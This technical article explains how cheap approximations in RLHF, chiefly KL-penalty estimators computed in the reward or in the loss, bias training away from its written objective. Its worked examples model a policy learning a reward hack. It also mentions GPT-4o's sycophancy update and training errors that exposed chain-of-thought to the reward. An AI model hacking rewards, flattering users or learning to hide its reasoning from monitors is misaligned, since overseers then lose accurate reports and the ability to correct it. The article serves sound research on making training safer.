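# Hidden Approximation Error in the Safety-Relevant Parts of AI Training Pipelines

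## Intended objectives, computed objectives and the error between them

Alignment training is the stage of building a language model in which developers shape how it behaves, including which requests it declines and when it corrects or agrees with a user. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Papers and manuals describe alignment training through an objective, a formula whose value the training should raise. Computers can seldom evaluate these formulas exactly. A typical one contains an average over every response the model could write, and there are too many to list. Engineers therefore use approximations that take less computation, such as an estimate from a handful of responses or a calculation stopped early.

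Most of these substitutes are good enough. Some have the right value but affect training in the wrong way, so the model trains toward a goal that nobody wrote down. The *intended objective* is the quantity that a training method's description gives as its goal. The *computed objective* is the quantity whose gradient the code follows, on average. *Approximation error* is the part of the difference between them that comes from replacing a computation with one that needs fewer resources.

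### From preferences to a penalised reward

The standard alignment pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers until it follows instructions. Next, people compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from this preference data to predict which response they prefer. Finally, the first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, used about 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

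The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which ties the chance that a person prefers one response to the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

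Reinforcement learning calls the model in training the *policy*, π, because it is a rule for choosing what to do, here a probability for every possible response. Left to chase the score alone, a policy soon finds text that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore adds a charge for moving away from a fixed *reference policy*, π_ref, usually the model as it stood after the first step. The full objective is

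J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over training prompts and over responses that the policy writes, and β sets the price of departure. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when the trained policy often produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the penalty's statistical role is to keep the policy near the region where the reward model had training data. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comedy of Estimators* that it should prevent language drift, over-optimisation of the reward, and the loss of earlier abilities.

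The objective has an exact solution, which gives a feel for how much hangs on β:

π⋆(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a single point higher, the ideal policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. Code that applied only half of the penalty at β = 0.1 would raise the ratio to roughly 485 million to 1, because the ratio grows exponentially with 1/β.

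Lambert notes that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026. Many developers of reasoning models, who train against automatic checks of mathematics or code, have switched it off.

### How code follows an objective it cannot evaluate

A language model has billions of adjustable weights, collectively written θ. The *gradient* of an objective J, written ∇J, is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast J would change if that weight moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes a gradient and moves the weights a small step along it.

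The exact gradient can't be computed for RLHF because J averages over every possible response to each prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and responses of 500 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible responses per prompt. With *sampling*, the policy generates a few responses, and the code treats them as representative. Shah and colleagues, for example, drew five per prompt.

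One difficulty remains. The weights affect the average reward through which responses the policy writes, and the code cannot differentiate through a random draw. The *policy gradient* solves this with a line of algebra. For one prompt,

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

The second equality holds because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. The last expression is an average over the policy's responses, so a sample average can approximate it. In practice, the code samples responses from the policy, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score.

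Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their changes add up to zero, and the same algebra then gives E[ ∇log π(y) ] = 0. Practitioners use this fact to subtract a baseline, such as the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, which makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. The same fact can also silently cancel a penalty, as a case below shows.

An *estimator* is a procedure that uses a sample to guess some quantity. Its *bias* is the difference between its average guess over endless repetitions and the true value. Its *variance* measures how widely individual guesses scatter around that average, and more samples reduce it.

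### Bias stays, noise averages out

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, split the gradient that code computes into three parts:

g = ∇J + b + n

Here b is the bias and n is noise that averages to zero. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure just described with sampled gradients. An approximation error in the gradient is the part of b that arises because the code replaced the exact calculation with one that takes less compute.

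A problem with a single weight shows why b and n deserve different treatment. Suppose training should minimise (θ − θ⋆)²/2. The best value is θ⋆ and the true gradient is θ − θ⋆. The code returns θ − θ⋆ + b + n, with b constant. With step size γ, each update is

θ ← θ − γ(θ − θ⋆ + b + n)

Without noise, each step multiplies the distance between θ and θ⋆ − b by 1 − γ, so training converges to θ⋆ − b. If θ⋆ is 2 and b is 0.5, θ converges to 1.5, and training for longer does not remove the error of 0.5.

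With the noise restored at variance σ², θ fluctuates around that same point with variance γσ²/(2 − γ). For σ = 1, the standard deviation of θ is 0.23 when γ = 0.1 and 0.07 when γ = 0.01. Averaging each gradient over 100 samples has a similar effect to reducing γ, because it divides σ² by 100. Neither reducing γ nor averaging affects the missing 0.5.

The run also looks healthy, because the average computed gradient falls to zero as θ nears 1.5, as it would in a finished run. The run has in fact finished, because it has minimised the computed objective, (θ − θ⋆ + b)²/2.

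The pattern carries over from the parabola to large models. For a broad class of smooth functions, Ajalloeian and Stich bound the final error by a floor made of two terms, a noise term proportional to the step size and a bias term that does not depend on it. Applied to the parabola, their bias term equals b²/2, exactly the loss at θ⋆ − b. They also separate bias that scales with the true gradient from bias that does not. If the first kind is smaller than the gradient, it fades as training approaches the optimum and only slows progress. The second kind persists, and in a bad case the error never levels off. Their example is a function with slope 1 everywhere to the right of x = 1 and a constant bias of −2. The computed slope there is −1, so gradient descent moves away from the minimum forever.

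Developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers, which rescale each step by the size of recent gradients. This rescaling does not remove the bias either. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) proves that, for two of these optimisers, Adagrad and RMSProp, the distance from a stationary point after n steps is of order log n/√n plus a term for the bias. The log n/√n term vanishes as n grows, but the bias term remains as long as the bias does.

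The discussion so far concerns where a run eventually ends up, but real runs stop early. *Bias-Variance Tradeoff in a Sliding Window Implementation of the Stochastic Gradient Algorithm* (2019) used simulations to compare a biased gradient estimator with unbiased ones of increasing variance. The biased estimator did better at first but worse in the long run, and how long its advantage lasted depended on the variance of the unbiased estimator. An engineer who can run only a few hundred steps may therefore have good reason to prefer a slightly biased gradient with low variance to an unbiased one with high variance. How much a nonzero b matters depends on its size and direction and on the length of the run.

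### Three things that look like approximation error

A trained model can miss its developers' wishes for reasons that have nothing to do with cheap arithmetic.

The most common error is an objective that was wrong to begin with. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ground-truth reward, which encodes what people want and which nobody can query, from the proxy that the reward model supplies. Even with unlimited computing power, training would still optimise the proxy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained a summariser on 60,000 human labels, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the source. These made up 71% of its output on one dataset and 98% on another, yet labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The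 researchers concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. In a better-known case, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Lambert points out that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it rewards support over accuracy.

Coding bugs are another source of error, and the same 2019 paper describes one. A rewrite of the code flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, the model stayed fluent while being trained toward the lowest possible ratings. Because the labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

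That bug was visible in the output, but others are not. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one involving the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Developers who want to monitor that reasoning try to keep it away from the reward, so that the model has no incentive to make it look better. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed. OpenAI discovered a similar fault after building a system to scan past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

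Sampling noise can also be mistaken for approximation error. It makes two runs of the same code differ and can make either look bad, but it does not shift results in a consistent direction.

One can often tell these apart by asking what would close the gap:

| Source of the gap | Many more samples | Code corrected to match its written formula | The written quantity computed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
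| Sampling noise | shrinks | no change | gone |
| Coding bug | no change | gone | no change |
| Badly chosen objective | no change | no change | no change |
| Approximation error | no change | no change | gone |

The last row assumes that the approximate method stays the same. Researchers can put the last column into practice with an *exact reference run*, in which they remove one approximation, leave everything else unchanged, and treat the difference in outcome as the effect of that approximation. For a full-sized model, this often takes too much compute or is impossible, so researchers tend to do it on toy problems, and someone then has to argue that the result also applies to full-sized models.

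### A case on the boundary

The categories are harder to apply when code correctly implements a formula that does not do what the programmer believed. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes such a case in a central part of RLHF. To estimate the KL penalty, a programmer samples a response y from the policy and computes log π(y) − log π_ref(y), which on average equals the KL divergence by definition. The programmer then puts this estimate into the loss, the number that training minimises, and lets the software differentiate it automatically.

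The reference policy is fixed, so the gradient of that expression is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero. The penalty therefore has the right value but, on average, does not move the policy toward the reference. Multiplying β by ten only makes the penalty's gradient noise ten times larger. The software's gradient leaves out the effect of the weights on which responses the policy writes, and for this estimate the entire average gradient comes from that effect.

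Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects differentiate a KL estimate, as does the published pseudocode of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO uses a different estimate, whose gradient is nonzero but still wrong.

By elimination, this is an approximation error. The code matches the pseudocode line for line, so a reviewer who compared the two would pass it. The objective is also correct, and more samples only bring the average gradient closer to zero, which is the wrong value. A fair objection is that an approximation normally has some benefit, whereas here a correct gradient takes about as much compute. Tang and Munos give a one-line replacement.

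At least for the purposes of definition, the last column of the table is enough to classify this as approximation error, even though nobody decided to accept it. If the program could add up π(y)[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] over every possible response, automatic differentiation would give the right gradient, because the weight π(y) would be in the formula for the software to differentiate. With sampling, that weight determines which responses are drawn but no longer appears in the formula. The error therefore exists only because a sample replaced the sum. Calling it a conceptual bug instead makes little difference, as long as no one expects ordinary code review to catch it.

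### Hidden errors and the components where they matter

An approximation error is *hidden* when neither the usual training logs nor the written description of the method reveals it. The vanishing penalty meets both conditions, because the paper gives the full objective, including the KL term, and the log accurately plots an estimate of the KL divergence. If the policy drifts, the curve rises, but it would also rise in a correct run with a small β, so the natural response is to raise β and wait.

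A paper may state that it used a small ensemble or a truncated calculation without showing how far the result lies from the exact one. The kind of inspection that finds wiring faults does little to reveal this approximation error. Redwood Research estimated that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have exposed the chain-of-thought error, since a single offending input is visibly wrong. No single sample reveals a biased gradient, because each is a legitimate draw and the error is in their average.

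Here, a component of training is *safety-relevant* if it carries a constraint, a penalty, an uncertainty estimate or a preference signal. These parts restrain the optimiser or convey what people want. Their failures are easy to miss because a penalty that is too weak makes the reward rise faster, whereas a badly wrong gradient of the reward term stops the reward rising and prompts someone to investigate. The label describes a component's function and does not imply that every error in it does harm. Shah and colleagues, for instance, measured the effect of different KL estimates on mathematics and science questions, not on safe behaviour.

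Approximations enter such components throughout the pipeline. Tuning pipeline-level settings, such as β or the mix of training data, by gradient requires a hypergradient, which is the effect of a setting on the outcome of an entire training run, and engineers usually cut this calculation short. Low-rank adapters can be used at any training step. They restrict the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, whereas full fine-tuning could change every weight freely. In the reward model, a few copies trained on the same data represent all the reward functions that the data would allow, and the disagreement among them is used to measure uncertainty. Adversarial training, which developers sometimes add, should prepare a model for the worst possible input but in practice uses the worst input that a short search finds. Private training limits what a model can reveal about any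 one record, but this depends on the code matching the assumptions of a proof. In the reinforcement learning step, the responses often come from a slightly older or numerically different copy of the policy, although the formula requires the current one. In the objective itself, an estimate from a few sampled log-probabilities replaces the KL divergence.

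## Estimating the KL penalty that keeps a model near its reference

For a single response, comparing the policy with the reference takes little work. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the log-ratio between the two policies is a sum over positions:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [ log π(y_t|y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|y_<t) ]

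Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the *prefix*, meaning everything before that token, including the prompt. Running each model once over the text gives every term.

The KL divergence is the average of this sum over all the responses that the policy could write, which are too numerous to list. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that an exact calculation is hard even for some finite-state machines, which are far simpler than neural networks. An exact sum is possible at any one position, because the model has already computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but there are too many prefixes to do this for all of them.

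### Three estimates of one number

Code therefore samples a few responses and computes an estimate from each. Three formulas are in common use, and their names come from a 2020 blog post by the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman. With u = π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x), they are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the log-ratio itself, the unbiased estimate from the previous section. A single value can be negative, although the divergence never is.

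k3 adds u − 1 to k1. The average of u under the policy is Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1, so the addition averages to zero and k3 is unbiased too. It also makes every value non-negative, and it often reduces the scatter, because u − 1 is low where −log u is high. k2 is biased, though the bias is small when the two policies are close.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model can answer a prompt in only two ways, honestly or with a reward hack, a trick that earns reward without doing the task. The reference policy uses the hack with probability 0.001. Partway through training, the policy uses it half the time.

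| Estimate | Value for a trick response | Value for an honest response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.21 | −0.69 | 2.76 |
| k2 | 19.31 | 0.24 | 9.78 |
| k3 | 5.22 | 0.31 | 2.76 |

The exact divergence is 2.76. Both k1 and k3 average to this value, and k3 has the smaller standard deviation (2.5 against 3.5). k2 is too high by a factor of 3.5. On these figures k3 is the best choice, and GRPO's designers chose it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they justified the choice by citing k3's reputation as an unbiased estimator.

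k3 can be inaccurate even when it is used only to measure the divergence. When the policy has almost stopped writing something that the reference writes often, u is very large on the rare occasions when the policy does write it, and the average of u equals 1 only if those occasions are included. Liu and colleagues showed this by drawing 10,000 samples from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 and comparing it with one whose standard deviation was 1. The true divergence was 1.134. In four repetitions, k1 gave between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98. The variance of k3 is infinite in this case, so even 10,000 samples usually miss the draws that would raise the average.

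Amini and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The k1 estimate of the divergence from the original model was 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for single-sample estimates. The k3 estimate was 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the low k3 estimate to numerical instability. A developer monitoring k3 during training would have underestimated the drift by about 7%.

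### The half of the gradient that automatic differentiation misses

The gradient of the penalty matters more for training than its value. Engineers can put the KL estimate *in reward* or *in loss*. In reward, the code subtracts β times the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, then computes the policy gradient as usual. Early RLHF systems did this with k1. In loss, the code adds β times the estimate to the loss and computes its gradient by automatic differentiation, as GRPO does with k3.

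The two positions give different gradients. Write k(y) for any of the estimates and apply the product rule to its average:

∇ Σ π(y) k(y) = Σ k(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇k(y)

= E[ k(y) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇k(y) ]

The first term measures how changing the weights affects which responses the policy writes. The second measures how it affects the estimate for a response already written. Putting the estimate in the reward produces only the first term. Putting it in the loss produces only the second, because the software can't differentiate through the random draw. If k is unbiased for every policy, the two terms add up to the correct gradient, but either term alone may be wrong.

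For k1, the second term is zero, so k1 in loss gives the vanishing penalty described in the previous section. The first term is therefore the entire gradient, so k1 in reward is correct.

k2 looks like the worst of the three in the table, yet it works in the loss. Its derivative is

∇k2 = [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] ∇log π(y)

which is k1 times ∇log π(y), exactly what k1 in reward computes. Liu and colleagues prove the equivalence under two conditions. The samples must come from the current policy, and the code must treat the whole response as one action, squaring the log-ratio of the complete text. A sum of squares computed token by token is a different quantity.

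k3 in loss has the derivative (1 − u)∇log π(y). The 1 averages away, which leaves

−E[ u ∇log π(y) ] = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The code follows the gradient of a real KL divergence, but with the two policies swapped, so the average runs over the reference's responses instead of the policy's. Tang and Munos argue that even this regularisation is accidental. Multiplying the added term u − 1 by any number λ leaves the KL estimate unbiased but changes the gradient in the loss to λ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π). Setting λ to 2 doubles the penalty and setting it to 0 removes it, while the logged average stays the same.

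Researchers disagree about which KL to call "reverse", so the formula is a more reliable guide than the name when comparing papers. The usage here follows Shah and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the "reverse" KL and KL(π_ref ‖ π) the "forward" KL. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref ‖ π) the reverse, because it reverses the intended one. The claim that k3 in loss "minimises the reverse KL" is therefore true under Tang and Munos's definition but false under the one used here.

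The remaining case, k3 in reward, follows by subtraction. Since both terms for k3 must add up to ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref), the first alone is

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The code applies the right penalty but also pushes the policy away from the reference, as measured by the KL in the opposite direction. k3 is never negative for any single sample, so it penalizes responses the policy writes less often than the reference as well as those it writes more often. Penalizing an underused response makes it rarer, which raises u and increases the next penalty.

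### How often the trick wins

In the two-outcome example, suppose that the trick earns a reward of 1 and an honest answer earns 0, and that training follows the average gradient exactly until the policy stops changing. The policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of using the trick.

With k1 in the reward, training reaches the exact solution given earlier, which weights each response by its reference probability times e^(r/β). At β = 0.2, the trick has weight 0.001 × e^5 ≈ 0.148 and the honest answer has weight 0.999, so the trained model uses the trick about 13% of the time (0.148/1.147).

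With k3 in loss, the reward raises the log-odds of the trick at a rate p(1 − p), where p is the trick's probability, and the penalty lowers them at a rate β(p − 0.001). Both rates equal 0.16 at p ≈ 0.80, so p settles there. With k1 in loss, nothing opposes the reward, and p goes to 1.

| Version | Average penalty gradient at p = 0.5 (exact value 1.73) | Final rate of the trick, β = 0.2 | Final rate, β = 0.05 |
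|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | 1.73 | 13% | over 99.99% |
| k2 in loss | 1.73 | 13% | over 99.99% |
| k3 in loss | 0.50 | 80% | 95% |
| k3 in reward | 1.23 | 100% | 100% |
| k1 in loss | 0 | 100% | 100% |

k3 in reward does badly although its gradient at p = 0.5 is closer to the exact value than that of k3 in loss. At p = 0.99, it charges an honest answer 18.9 points of reward and the trick 1.2.

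At β = 0.05, hacking is more common under the intended penalty than under k3 in loss. The two versions cross near β = 0.11, where both settle at about 89% hacking, so the biased version is not always the weaker penalty. The intended KL penalizes the policy according to how far it has raised the probability of the trick, and a reward that is large enough relative to β outweighs that penalty. The opposite KL mainly keeps the policy from abandoning what the reference does often, and it leaves honest answers a share of roughly β, whatever the trick is.

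That last property matters most for very rare behaviour. If the reference used the trick once in a billion responses, the intended penalty at β = 0.2 would limit the trained policy to using it about once in 7 million. The opposite KL would still let the policy use it in 80% of responses. Real training could reward the trick only after sampling it, which might never happen, but once the policy had found it, k3 in loss would do little to keep it rare.

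The formulas for individual samples show the same asymmetry. Liu and colleagues compare the coefficient of ∇log π(y), which is log(π/π_ref) in the correct gradient and 1 − π_ref/π for k3 in the loss. When the policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely than the reference does, these coefficients are 6.9 and 0.999, and when it makes a response 1,000 times less likely, they are −6.9 and −999. They almost agree near the reference, at 0.095 and 0.091 for a response that the policy makes 10% more likely.

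### The effect of a token on later tokens

The example so far has treated a response as one action. Most code works on tokens instead, which introduces another error that would remain even if every token had the correct local gradient.

The correct gradient for a full response is

E[ Σ_t ∇log π(y_t|y_<t) · Σ_(s≥t) log( π(y_s|y_<s) / π_ref(y_s|y_<s) ) ]

The gradient term for each token includes its own log-ratio and all later ones, because the token changes the prefixes on which later tokens are conditioned. Earlier log-ratios drop out because the token can't affect them. Differentiating a sum of token-level penalties keeps only the token's own log-ratio (s = t) and omits the later ones.

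In another invented example, a response has two steps. The first token is A or B, and the policy and the reference both choose each half the time, so the local penalty on that choice is zero. After A, the policy continues as the reference would. After B, its continuation has a KL penalty of 10. The correct gradient lowers the log-odds of B at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. The token-level loss gives no gradient on the first choice and changes only the text after B.

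The numbers in the two-outcome example above apply if one token decides whether the model will use a trick. If the thousandfold increase is spread evenly over 500 tokens, each log-ratio is only 0.0138, and k3 in loss gives 0.0137, which is nearly correct. But the first token of the response then gets a penalty of 0.0137, when it should get the sum of all 500 log-ratios, 6.9. Estimating the penalty token by token can reduce the estimator's error while increasing the error from ignoring later tokens.

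Tang and Munos show that the two errors combine when k3 is used in the loss. At each position the gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), but the prefixes are sampled from π, so the result is not even a partial gradient of a standard KL divergence between full responses.

### Experiments with exact gradients

Tang and Munos checked the theory directly on a problem small enough to solve exactly, using policies that choose among 100 options. When the policy started away from the reference and followed k1 in loss, it drifted further away, because the zero-average noise moved the weights at random. k3 in loss brought the policy closer, though more slowly than the correct gradient did. With a reward added, however, k3 in loss converged to the best policy for the opposite KL. More samples brought it closer to that wrong target, as expected of a bias.

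Shah and colleagues ran a similar check on sequences. Their toy autoregressive model writes strings of zeros and ones, and two adjustable parameters set how the probability of a one depends on the number of ones so far. The model is simple enough that they could compute the exact gradient and measure each version's bias against it over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences. Only k1 in reward had low bias. The highest bias came from k3 in reward, and k3 in loss also had high bias and variance.

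### Experiments with language models

At full scale no exact gradient exists, so researchers have to judge by how training goes. The clearest prediction is that training with k1 in the loss should look like training without a penalty. Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with β = 0.5 and eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. The run was almost indistinguishable from one without a penalty. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the two runs began alike, but the k1 run later moved further from the reference than the run without a penalty.

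Shah and colleagues saw more damage when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 in loss, Llama became unstable at three of the four settings. Qwen became unstable at β = 1 and matched a run without a penalty at β = 0.05. They suggest that the cause is the gradient noise this version adds.

k3 in reward failed more consistently. Both models collapsed, partly or completely, at every β that Shah and colleagues tried. An unstable run like this is at least visible.

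k3 in loss trained stably, and this is the main evidence against treating the bias as a serious defect in practice. Shah and colleagues describe the result as surprising. It also remained stable when they trained on stale samples, where the run without any penalty became unstable. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and plotted reward against divergence from the reference. k3 in loss and the correct estimate traced similar curves. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two KLs to be nearly equal.

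In their other experiment, the policy was further from its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, with no reward. Using k3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and the gradient that included later tokens reduced it faster, especially with added variance reduction. So the form of the penalty mattered when the two models were far apart, at least for imitation. Tang and Munos speculate that long reinforcement learning runs could also move a policy this far from its reference, but they did not test this.

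A stable run with k3 in loss may still produce a worse model. Shah and colleagues compared k3 in loss with k1 in reward after 250 training steps at β = 0.05. For Qwen2.5-7B, k1 in reward scored 6.21% higher on two mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. These are average relative gains, so a rise from 50 to 53 points would count as 6%. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%), so Qwen's larger science gain does not prove that the correct penalty preserves knowledge outside the training task.

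Comparing the two at the same β is difficult because one value of β can restrain a model by very different amounts, as the two-outcome example shows. Part of a gain may therefore come from the strength of the penalty. Shah and colleagues also found that k1 in reward did better at β = 0.3 and 1, which makes it less likely that penalty strength explains the whole gain. They examined the models' drift and the randomness of their output, but neither explained the scores.

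A separate test gives the theory better support. If k3 in loss does worse because half of its gradient is missing, adding the other half should help. Shah and colleagues put k3 in both reward and loss for 150 steps at β = 0.1. This combination beat k3 in loss alone and did better on the science questions than any other version. Training collapses with k3 in reward alone, so without the derivation there would be little reason to add it to a stable method.

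Benchmark scores can also be lower with a correct penalty than with a faulty one. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of the penalty on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which averaged 19.0 on mathematics tests before training. It reached 41.4 without a penalty, 41.8 with k1 in loss, 31.4 with k3 in loss and 29.6 with k2 in loss. The correct penalty, k2, scored lowest, which is unsurprising at β = 0.5 because a working penalty holds the model near a reference that scored 19.0. In the training logs, k2 kept the model closer to the reference, and rewards varied less. A high score therefore can't establish that a penalty works, and the high scores here mostly indicate that no penalty was acting on the model.

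All three groups measured performance on mathematics, science and similar reasoning questions. None measured safe behaviour, so their experiments don't show whether the wrong KL lets through more sycophancy, deception or reward hacking. Their rewards also came largely from checking answers, which gives a model less room to exploit flaws in the reward than a learned reward model would.

### Putting the missing terms back

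The simplest fix is to use k1 in reward. In several popular training libraries this takes one or two settings, which Shah and colleagues list for VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. Because the change is so small, it is also easy to get wrong.

GRPO complicates the KL penalty because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that training collapsed on all three of their models when they subtracted the KL estimate from the reward before this normalisation. They show that the normalisation turns the expected reward into a nonlinear function, so reward and penalty no longer combine by simple subtraction.

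In the extreme case where every response in a group is correct, the only differences left are in the KL estimate. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels β, so even the smallest penalty becomes a full-strength training signal. Shah and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by using an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the two sets of results are compatible.

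Yao and colleagues instead add the penalty after normalisation, giving each token the sum of the log-ratios from its own position onward, a change of about ten lines of code. They measured the share of problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Their 30-billion-parameter model rose from 22% with the usual penalty in the loss to 45%, while their 4-billion-parameter model fell from 51% to 42%. Restoring the effect on later tokens makes the gradient match the written objective more closely, but on this evidence it does not reliably raise scores.

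DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept k3 in the loss and changed its weight. As it describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it multiplies k3 at every token by the importance ratio w = π/π_old, where π_old is the slightly older policy that wrote the sample. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, had identified this missing ratio as an error in GRPO's penalty and derived the same correction. Differentiating the product gives

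∇(w · k3) = w [ (u − 1 − log u) + (1 − u) ] ∇log π = −w log u ∇log π

with all the probabilities now referring to one token. Everything that made k3 differ from k1 cancels, in each sample and not merely on average.

The ratio corrects the gradient even when samples are fresh and π_old equals π, because w then equals 1 but still depends on π, so automatic differentiation includes its gradient. The correction also removes the very large multiplier. For a token that the policy has made 1,000 times less likely than the reference does, the factor before weighting falls from 999 to 6.9. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes lower sample quality and unstable training to the large, noisy updates that occur without the correction.

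*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the corrected gradient as unbiased, which is true for the token-level KL averaged over prefixes generated by the old policy, but not for the KL between complete responses, because the per-token ratio does not correct for later tokens. Yao and colleagues make the same point about importance weights in general. Correcting the full objective would require the ratio for the entire response, which is a product of hundreds of token ratios. Shah and colleagues warn that this product has high variance for long responses.

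### Sampling less of the sum

Other repairs reduce the noise by replacing part of the sampling with exact calculation. At each position of a sampled response, the code can compute the KL divergence between the two policies' full next-token distributions and add up the results, which leaves the sampled prefixes as the only source of randomness. This is called a *Rao-Blackwellized* estimator, after a theorem in statistics about replacing a random quantity with its conditional average.

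Amini and colleagues prove that the Rao-Blackwellized estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of k1. In their film-review experiment, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. The benefit carried over to training. They trained 18 models with each method, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Of the models with the best available trade-off between high reward and low divergence, 76% were trained with that estimator, and the share rose to 95% among models with a divergence below 5.

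Differentiating the exact sums directly in the loss gives the right gradient at each position but still omits the effect of earlier tokens on which prefixes arise. The gradient estimator of Amini and colleagues includes a separate term for that effect.

Amini and colleagues calculate that summing over the vocabulary does not change how the computing time scales. In *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that memory is a tighter limit during training. Their top-k estimator sums over only the most probable tokens, which hold most of the probability, and applies importance weights to samples from an older policy. They report that it closely tracks the Rao-Blackwellized estimate with almost no variance. Omitting the other tokens adds a new approximation error that depends on how much the model and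 its reference differ in the probabilities they assign to those tokens.

A more common way to control noise is to clip the log-ratio, replacing any value above a threshold τ with τ and any value below −τ with −τ. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) separates the resulting error into sampling error and clipping error. The bound on sampling error grows with τ but shrinks as developers add prompts and responses. Clipping error does not shrink with more data, because clipping changes the objective.

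In the two-outcome example, with k1 in reward and β = 0.2, the log-ratio for the trick settles at 4.86, so a threshold of 5 has no effect on the final policy. A threshold of 3 caps the penalty on the trick at 0.6, below its reward of 1, and the trick's final rate rises from 13% to 86%. At a threshold of 2, the penalties on the two responses can differ by at most 0.8, so the penalty can't outweigh the reward however far the policy drifts, and the policy ends up using the trick every time.

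## Policy updates computed on samples from a slightly different model

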